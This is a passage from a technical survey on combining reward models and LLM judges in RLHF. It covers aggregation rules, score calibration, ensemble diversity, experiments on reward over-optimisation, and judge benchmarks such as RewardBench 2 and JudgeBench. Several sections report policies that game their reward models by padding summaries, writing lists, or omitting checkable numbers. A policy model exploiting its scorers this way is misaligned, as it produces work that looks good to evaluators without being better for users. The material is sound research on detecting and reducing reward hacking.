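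The minimum avoids overrating a bad response as long as at least one member does not overrate it, but a single member that underrates a good response can give it a low combined score. If four members score a response at 2.0 and the fifth scores it at 0.5, the minimum ranks it below A, while every other rule in the table ranks it above A. Coste and colleagues point out that the minimum has no setting to tune but is sometimes so conservative that it reduces performance.

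The minimum also gets harsher as the ensemble grows. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied it in simulated robots that learn from a fixed dataset. If N members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected minimum ≈ μ − σ·Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)),

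where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The minimum therefore behaves like the mean minus about 1.2 standard deviations for 5 members, 1.6 for 10 and 2.5 for 100. One of the robot tasks needed 500 networks to learn stably. An and colleagues linked such large numbers to networks that reacted to changes in their input in similar ways, which left some risky actions with too small a penalty.

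The two penalty rules treat disagreement as a sign of error. This works against a policy that exploits one member, because once that member's score is far enough above the ensemble's mean, raising it further lowers the total. With the variance penalty, this happens when the score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, or one point at λ = 0.5. The penalty can also rank a response below another even though no member gives it a lower score. With the same variance penalty, a response with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 gets a total of 0.88, while a response that every member scores at 1 gets 1.0.

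The choice also depends on the size of the penalty, λ. In the example, A beats B only if λ is above about 0.25. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning runs, and at 0.1 B would win. They found that most reasonable values worked in their experiments, but a value that suits one set of reward models may not suit another. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, which makes the same λ twice as severe. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, since it grows in proportion to the scores. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) calls that rule a lower confidence bound and reports that it performed about as well as the plain mean.

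Majority voting suits prompted judges that return only a verdict. To evaluate their policies, Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model compare two responses eight times in each order and took the majority of the 16 verdicts. Voting works when each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently. It ignores how strongly each judge prefers a response, so if only one judge detects a dangerous error, the others outvote it. It also doesn't give a single response a score, so developers who want to use votes in reinforcement learning have to convert them into something like a win rate.

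### Weighting unequal members

A plain average or vote treats all scorers as equally reliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026) criticizes panels that average their judges' probabilities for this, and proposes estimating each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without human labels.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tests several weighted versions of majority voting. One weights each judge by the log-odds that it is right, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and a judge with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one 90% judge outweighs five 60% judges. This weighting is the best one if the judges' errors are independent, but otherwise it overcounts judges that repeat one another's mistakes.

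The weights can also vary between responses. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues train a small model to set the weights for each example and combine the judges' full probability distributions over scores. They found that the best way to combine judges depended on both the task and the judges in the panel.

### Making the scores comparable

Most of these rules assume that a score of 1.0 means the same thing from every member. Scalar reward models trained on comparisons do not satisfy this assumption, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. If r(x, y) fits the comparisons, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well, where C(x) is any function of the prompt alone.

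A single reward model's offset for a prompt doesn't affect the choice among responses to that prompt, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. The members of an ensemble can each have a different offset for the same prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and median of their scores meaningless.

To see why, suppose that member 1's offset for this prompt is five points lower. It now scores A at −4.0 and B at −2.0, so it still scores B two points higher. These are the lowest scores for both responses, so the minimum picks B. The minimum is meant to protect against one faulty member, but here it depends on that member alone. The variance penalty also switches to B, which gets −0.41 against −2.00 for A. The median still picks A, but it would pick B if member 1 kept its original scores while two of the others moved down five points and two moved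 up five, because member 1 would then supply the median for both responses.

If a scorer's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, this does not change which response to a prompt the mean or the majority vote selects. The offset changes every response's mean equally, and a vote compares each scorer's scores only with one another.

These offsets can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on RewardBench. On reasoning questions, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the better response's score but only 0.09 for the gap between the better and worse responses' scores. If the models' errors on the two responses had been independent and equally large, the variance of the gap would have been about twice that of a single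 score. Nearly all the variation therefore shifted both scores together and was irrelevant to choosing between the responses. On chat questions the two variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models differed more on which response was better and by how much.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offsets during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η·(r⁺ + r⁻)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and η is a small number, 0.01 in the paper's experiments. A model that scores a pair at 7 and 5 has the same Bradley-Terry loss as one that scores it at 1 and −1, but the extra term adds 1.44 to the first model's loss and nothing to the second's. The term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero without constraining the gap between the two scores. The paper's equation adds the term to a quantity that training maximises, which would push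 the average away from zero, so the sign appears to be a misprint. The documentation of two training libraries, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* and Swift, treats the term as a penalty to minimise. Both libraries leave it off by default, so a developer who combines ready-made reward models cannot assume that their offsets match.

A simpler adjustment is to standardise each member's scores:

standardised score = (s − μᵢ)/τᵢ

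Here μᵢ and τᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of member i's scores on a set of calibration responses. If one judge averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, its score of 8 becomes 2.0. If another averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, its score of 85 becomes 1.5. Afrin and Shihab calculate μᵢ and τᵢ on data they use for nothing else. Recalculating them on every new batch from the policy would reset the average to zero each time and hide any overall improvement.

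Standardisation matters even when scores are simply averaged, because a member whose scores are spread ten times as widely as the others' has ten times the influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early project that trained game-playing and robot-control policies from human comparisons, normalised each ensemble member separately before averaging.

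Normalizing each member's scores with a single mean and standard deviation cannot remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt, as Afrin and Shihab warn. A member could score poems two points too low and code two points too high and still have the right average. To cancel the offset for a particular prompt, a developer can subtract the member's score for a fixed reference response to that prompt. Any error in scoring the reference then affects the scores of all other responses to that prompt.

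Some scorers have a meaningful zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, can go into an ensemble without adjustment. A prompted judge uses the scale stated in its prompt, but it may still score systematically too low or too high. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) corrects for this with isotonic calibration, which fits a curve mapping each judge's scores to human scores and requires only that the curve never slope downwards.

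### How members come to differ

No rule helps if all members make the same mistakes, so developers need to make the members differ. The table lists five sources of difference from weakest to strongest. The order is a hypothesis based on how much the members still have in common.

| Source of difference | What varies | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Random choices of tokens | The model and the prompt |
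| Prompt wording | Instructions, scale or order of responses | The model |
| Fine-tuning seed | Starting weights of the scoring layer and order of the preference data | The pretrained model and the preference data |
| Pretraining seed | Starting weights of the whole network and the sample of pretraining text | The architecture, the source of the text and the preference data |
| Model family | Developer, architecture, data and training methods | Much of the public text used for pretraining |

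Averaging repeated samples from a judge can remove only the random variation in its scores. As the number of samples grows, the average approaches the judge's expected score, including any bias. Changing the prompt can change the expected score, but the same network still evaluates the response and may miss the same factual error under every prompt.

The usual way to build an ensemble of scalar reward models is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different random seeds, as Coste and colleagues did. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) saves memory by putting several scoring layers on one shared network, which leaves even less room for the members to differ. Christiano and colleagues varied the training data, giving each member a random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full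 dataset because reward models trained on less data were less accurate.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of the largest ones each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same summary 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

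Other steps are harder to test. Repeated samples and prompt wording apply mainly to prompted judges, and seeds mainly to trained reward models, so comparing them also means changing the type of scorer. The effect of model family is also uncertain, because developers train their models on overlapping text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. Afrin and Shihab could not compare single-family panels with mixed-family ones, because both of their two-member panels came from a single family.

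A new scorer helps an ensemble if it is reasonably accurate and errs on different responses from the existing members. Disagreement alone is not enough. A scorer that gave random scores would disagree with the others more than any model in the table, and would make the ensemble worse.

### One target or several goals

Developers also combine scores that measure different things, for example

total = w₁·helpfulness + w₂·safety.

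Members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A helpfulness scorer and a safety scorer can disagree and both be right, so taking a weighted mean of their scores does not make them an ensemble in the sense used here. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has an example that trains a policy with one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. A correct answer in the wrong format should score well on the first and badly on the second.

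Adding scores for different goals also does not average out errors. If only one scorer measures safety, its mistakes enter the total at their full weight, however many other goals the developer adds. The weights in this sum reflect how much the developer cares about each goal, whereas the weights in an ensemble reflect how reliable each member is.

Using an ensemble rule on a mixture of goals can therefore penalise the right behaviour. Suppose a refusal to help with a dangerous request scores 2 for safety and −2 for helpfulness, and a vague, evasive answer scores −0.5 on both. The refusal has the higher mean, 0 against −0.5. But its variance is 4, so subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance lowers its total to −2, while the evasive answer stays at −0.5. Taking the minimum score also ranks the evasive answer higher.

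A developer can avoid this by building a separate ensemble for each goal, applying the aggregation rule within each one, and then weighting the goals against each other. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks sets of items, keeps its ensembles separate in this way. For each objective, it takes the mean of that objective's reward models and subtracts 0.01 times their standard deviation. The coefficient is so small that the rule is close to a plain mean. In the five-member example, it would lower B's score by less than 0.01, and B would still rank above A.

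## Ensembles of trained reward models under optimisation

Early evidence on whether the members of a reward-model ensemble make different mistakes was discouraging. In a 2022 experiment described by Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained several language reward models and used their disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the models started from the same language model.

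In two papers from late 2023, researchers studied whether an ensemble can stop a policy from exploiting its reward. Coste and colleagues concluded that it nearly can, and Eisenstein and colleagues that it helps, but that policies still exploit errors that all its members share.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-scorer experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with openly available models. The initial policy, which had 1.4 billion parameters, answered each of about 46,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer marked the better answer. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed. Most runs used proxies with 44 million parameters, and some used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

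Because a gold scorer is more consistent than people, the researchers also made a noisy version of the data by reversing 25% of the labels, roughly how often human annotators disagree. They then optimised the policy against either a single proxy or an ensemble that combined its members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, which took around 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxy reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation in either case, but using the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

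These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed zero. The paper also compares gold scores prompt by prompt. Under noisy labels, the ensembles' answers scored higher than the single proxies' about 58% of the time, a more modest gain than 75% suggests. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72% of comparisons and the variance penalty won 74%.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score considerably. The plain mean did best under noisy labels with a KL weight of 0.1.

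Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five members disagreed during training. When the policy trained against the mean on noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was finding responses that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Ensembles still helped with larger proxies, more training data and 35% label noise. A run of 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000 stayed close to its best gold score. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

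The single proxy with the worst validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with better losses did. A developer who trains five models and keeps the one that scores best on held-out comparisons may therefore pick one that a policy can easily exploit, which is another reason to use an ensemble.

The paper's sample answers have faults that the gold score doesn't capture. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single proxy wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma a major hub. Policies trained against the cautious ensembles repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and another put it 70 miles to the east, when it is about 14 miles south of the centre.

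### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements instead of a gold scorer's labels. They studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to their source. The first two used human comparisons, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another. For each task, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, with five models from each of five pretraining runs.

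This let them build two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members come from one pretraining run, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. A larger reward model was the held-out scorer.

Reward models shared more of their errors when they came from the same pretraining run. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Other reward models from the same run scored those picks 1.96 points above average, and models from different runs scored them 1.68 points above. Measured against the models from different runs, the first model overestimated its gain by 0.53 points, and models from its own run repeated about half of that error.

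The ensembles' win rates show the same pattern. The table gives the share of prompts on which the held-out scorer preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. All reward models have 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
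| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On summaries, the pretraining ensemble cut the losses by about a third, from 14.7% of prompts to 10.0%. The fine-tuning ensemble cut them by about half as much. Eisenstein and colleagues generally found only small differences between aggregation rules, and the mean was best or close to it. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

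Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point, and they clearly over-optimised. The next table shows the average score the held-out scorer gave assistant replies when the reward models had only 220 million parameters. A smaller KL weight lets the policy optimise harder.

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
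| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At a weight of 0.05, the single model's score was already below its peak, while the pretraining ensemble's was still rising. The ensemble was also over-optimised once the weight fell to 0.025. Using a more cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, did not prevent this and gave a score of 0.64 at that weight, about half the plain mean's score. With larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles' scores showed no such fall at any weight tested.

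### Exploits that every member rewarded

A rising score from a held-out scorer does not prove that the responses are better, so Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the responses themselves. They found five features that changed dramatically during training, whether the policy was trained against a single 770-million-parameter reward model or a pretraining ensemble of them.

- **Assistant replies:** about half the replies were in list format. In the preference data, lists made up roughly 8% of the preferred replies and 8% of the rejected ones.
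- **Reddit summaries:** the summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch that they copied from the post also doubled. People in the preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.
- **Faithful summaries:** the summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers in the source. A summary that makes fewer specific statements has fewer chances to be wrong.

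Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons gave no simple reason to reward them. But three of the five individual members, and the ensemble, pushed the policy towards lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation for such cases is that ensemble members usually disagree about hard-to-classify responses that resemble their training data. On responses far from that data, the members may all extend the same pattern in the same direction and agree closely on a wrong score. The researchers suggest that this is also why ensembles helped little on the faithfulness task, where every model could find the same simple strategy of writing less.

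The paper infers that these changes are exploits because the responses no longer resemble the starting policy's responses or the preference data. It did not test whether people liked the lists less. The policies in this comparison were trained on the mean of the ensemble's rewards, not the minimum. A more cautious rule would probably not have helped much where every member rewarded the same feature, but it might have helped with lists, which only three members clearly encouraged.

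### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

The two papers' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an ensemble usually beats a single reward model, and Coste and colleagues also saw over-optimisation during reinforcement learning until they added a KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues say their findings were more negative because, unlike Coste and colleagues, they compared two kinds of ensemble, used human preferences and examined real exploits.

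Neither the kind of ensemble nor the size of the reward models explains why the two papers' results differ. Coste and colleagues got the more favourable result even though their ensemble members differed only in fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker option. Coste and colleagues' ensembles of 44-million-parameter models also held up, while Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles of 220-million-parameter models failed.

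The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues treated their gold scorer as the truth, so the labels contained no systematic error by definition, and the noise they added was random. Combining the members' scores removes much of the effect of this noise. Human preferences can also contain consistent biases, such as favouring longer responses, and every member learns these from the same data.

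The two papers also detected failure differently. Coste and colleagues treated a fall in the gold score as over-optimisation. If the gold scorer itself had rewarded lists, a policy that wrote only lists would have looked successful. Eisenstein and colleagues' held-out scorer had a similar weakness because they trained it on the same data as the reward models. They found the surviving exploits by counting lists, characters and numbers.

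Training length may also matter. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight, roughly until it stopped changing. Coste and colleagues followed single runs over time, and a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the exploits available at that distance from its starting point. However, Coste and colleagues' ensembles remained stable in a 10,000-step run, which weakens this explanation. Neither paper varied the labels, measurements and training length separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

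### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

A five-member ensemble needs about five times as much memory and computation as a single model to score a response. A pretraining ensemble also needs five separately pretrained language models, which few developers have. Several groups therefore looked for versions that need fewer resources.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and then averaged their weights into a single model:

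φ = (1/M)·Σ φᵢ

Here φᵢ stands for all the weights of reward model i. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Averaging works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network because their weights stay close enough that the average is also a good model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The researchers made their models differ by shuffling the data, varying settings such as the learning rate, and starting from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.

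On ordinary data, averaging the reward models' weights gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fitted the false labels less closely than the score-averaged ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

A possible explanation comes from a simplified model in the paper, in which a reward model first detects features of a response and then gives each one a coefficient in its score. If a fraction p of the fine-tuning runs learn a given feature, averaging the scores makes that feature contribute in proportion to p. Averaging the models' weights multiplies both the feature's detector and its coefficient by p, so the feature contributes in proportion to p².

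Suppose 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a chance pattern in the noisy data. Averaging scores gives the useful feature 4.5 times as much influence as the chance pattern, while averaging weights gives it about 20 times as much. Neither method reduces a bias that every run learns, because p, the share of runs that learn it, is then 1, and so is p².

Ramé and colleagues tested the method in training, using Reddit summaries and preference labels from a large language model. A policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same language model judged these comparisons, so the result measures success as rated by that model, much as in a gold-scorer experiment.

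Weight averaging delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. In every case, the score from a separate reward model rose and eventually fell. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

The comparison with ordinary ensembles is limited because the researchers had the resources for only two members in the ensemble that averaged scores. An average of two sets of weights did better than that ensemble in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but the experiments do not show how it would compare with a five-member ensemble.

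Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a weight-averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. They also acknowledge that weight averaging cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, which were the most useful ensemble members in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Ramé and colleagues add that if all the models favour long summaries, their average will probably do so too.

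### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Another way to save memory is to keep several members but let them share most of their network. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

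new weights = W + BA

The matrices B and A are long and thin, so they contain few numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, then B and A together have about 65,000 entries, compared with 17 million in W. Each ensemble member has its own B and A and shares everything else with the others. Zhai and colleagues trained adapters that amounted to 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

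Ensemble members that share a base model and differ only in their adapters tend to agree too often. With ordinary adapters, disagreement between members rose quickly at the start of training and then stopped distinguishing good responses from those of an over-optimised policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that encourages differences between the adapters.

The term measures how many independent directions the members' A matrices contain when stacked on top of one another. The measure is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For five members with one row each, it is 1 if the rows are identical and √5, or about 2.24, if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. With this term, the members' disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

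Greater diversity did not prevent over-optimisation on its own. In a summarisation experiment with a 6-billion-parameter gold scorer, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against the mean of the five scores still over-optimised significantly. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the over-optimisation. The penalised policy scored lower on the reward models but higher on the gold scorer. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that the plain mean is the weakest rule for combining scores when a policy can exploit individual ensemble members.

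Zhai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on conversations with an assistant, using human preferences, and again got better gold scores than with a single reward model. That result is less convincing because the gold scorer, though trained on more data, had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was checking. The researchers also warn that the penalty can discourage good but unusual responses.

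Ahmed and colleagues gave one shared network three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy for 15 passes over the data, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold scorer, and repeated each run with three seeds. The shared network did about as well as three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. Training the shared network took one pass over the preference data, compared with three for the separate models.

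Surprisingly, three layers on one network work as well as three separate networks, possibly because separate fine-tuning runs add little diversity and so sharing a network loses little. The comparison was also easier than it could have been, because the ensembles had only three members. Ahmed and colleagues chose that size on the grounds that earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable improvement from three members to four.

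### Larger models and repeated rounds of training

The largest policy with a published size in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Few researchers have since tested trained ensembles on larger policies, so it is uncertain whether the gains hold for them.

Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over several rounds of reward modelling and policy training. Different ways of combining reward models performed similarly. Ensembles and weight averaging, for example, differed only at moderate KL divergences. The paper therefore recommends the method that needs the least compute. Larger reward models gained more from being combined than smaller ones, which is mildly encouraging for developers working at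 a larger scale.

More recent work has been mainly theoretical. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer one reason why different rules may give similar results. They show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all special or approximate cases of one formula:

combined score = −β·log[(1/k)·Σ e^(−rᵢ/β)]

The combined score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. For response B in the earlier example, with scores of 3.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, it is 1.2 when β is very large, 0.94 at β = 1 and 0.72 at β = 0.1, and it approaches 0.6 as β shrinks further. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty. With that choice, a developer who keeps the policy close to its starting point has little reason to use anything but the mean.

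The same argument gives a recommended weight for the variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β), but this is hard to apply when the KL penalty is weak. At the KL weight of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, at least a hundred times what they used. Response B would then score about −40, although no member scored it below 0.6. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance penalty is too pessimistic at small β. They also calculate that a variance estimate from five members is typically off by about 70%. Their paper contains no policy-training experiments, so it doesn't show that the recommended weight works better than one chosen by trial and error.

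Some methods without a separate reward model also take the lowest score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies directly on preferences, derives a reward from each policy's probabilities and uses the lowest reward.

When RLHF is repeated over several rounds, a better reward model may not be enough to correct over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that a policy that had over-optimised in one round was hard to repair in the next, and that continuing from the previous round's policy made the problem worse. Moving its weights part of the way back towards their starting values led to steady improvement, but starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most stable option.

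## Accuracy of single judges and panels on fixed tests

Unlike the members of a trained ensemble, an off-the-shelf prompted judge needs no preference data, but this helps only if it ranks responses about as well as a trained model. Researchers check this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of responses with known correct rankings. No policy trains on the scores, so a benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses, not on responses that a policy has learned to produce to exploit the judge.

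### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the scorer has to rate the good one highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. These five domains cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, and focus (where the bad responses stray from the question).

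The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good scorer rates every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct ones similar scores.

Language models helped label the benchmark. In the factuality domain, two models judged each response and the researchers used a label only if both agreed, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with other model judges.

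Models that did well on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2. The top model in the paper's ranking, a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5% as a prompted judge.

Lail and Markham (2026) tested newer prompted judges on the same benchmark in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Their totals leave out Ties and give every prompt equal weight, while Malik and colleagues average the six domain scores. The table uses Lail and Markham's method for both sets of results, weighting each domain's score by its number of prompts.

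| Scorer | Type | Accuracy without Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89% |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Language model trained for judging | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average of eight scores, added criterion | Prompted | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one score | Prompted | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, one score | Prompted | 72% |

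The newer models appear worse than the older ones partly because the studies ran and scored their tests differently. Lail and Markham switched off their judges' reasoning modes and counted every tie as a mistake. Malik and colleagues tried two prompt formats for each model and reported the better result.

The scalar model's lead comes from domains where preference data are plentiful. It scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, compared with 80.5% and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, Gemini led 89.8% to 77.6%.

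### JudgeBench

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) focused on answers that are hard to check. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is correct.

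A prompted judge compares each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that chose between the two answers at random each time would score 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it and random guessing would score 50%. The rule is stricter for prompted judges, which makes the strongest ones' lead more impressive.

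| Scorer | Type | All pairs | Coding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Prompted, reasoning | 80.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted, reasoning | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| Skywork's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B judge | Generative | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6% | 59.5% |

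These results date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced all the prompted models in the table. But the advantage of reasoning is large. The o3-mini model scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, ten points lower than at high effort. Four of the five scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly half of the 42 coding pairs right.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it could have answered the question itself. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o solve the underlying problems, it got 54.6% right, close to its 56.6% accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o was more accurate at judging mathematics problems than at solving them (75.0% against 58.9%), but less accurate at judging coding problems than at solving them (59.5% against 73.8%).

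Together, the two benchmarks support replacing a trained scorer with a prompted judge only for some tasks. A judge that reasons does better when the right answer has to be worked out, but a small scalar model can still do better at recognising responses that people would prefer or consider safe. These results do not show which scorer to train against, since *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging accuracy and usefulness in training do not always improve together.

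### Creative writing

Fiction has no correct answer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) defines the better of two stories as the one that got more votes on a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts.

Vote counts also depend on timing and luck, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, so it could not have won by being online longer. Winners had more text than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. This left 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 older pairs for training.

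The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56–60% of the time. A scalar model and a generative reward model, each with at most 12 billion parameters, both reached 78% after training on the older pairs.

Reasoning did not help here, unlike on JudgeBench. A generative model that wrote an explanation before its verdict reached only 72%. It had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, so the experiment does not show that reasoning learned in another way would also hurt.

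Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from early 2025, and a newer judge might close the five-point gap. The trained models also had the advantage of learning from the same forum whose votes they had to predict. That advantage is useful to developers who have votes from their intended audience, but it may not carry over to other readers or kinds of story.

Fein and colleagues tested this with machine-written fiction. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained scalar model ranked the best and worst of each set. Human readers preferred the story ranked best 56.4% of the time. This is weak agreement for a choice between the top and bottom of 64, even if stories by the same two models vary less than stories by different people.

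### Biases and their size

A judge's verdict should not change when a developer changes something unrelated to quality. Jayarao and colleagues made several such changes to samples from RewardBench and recorded how often a 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict, with and without its reasoning mode.

| Change | Verdict unchanged, no reasoning | Verdict unchanged, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
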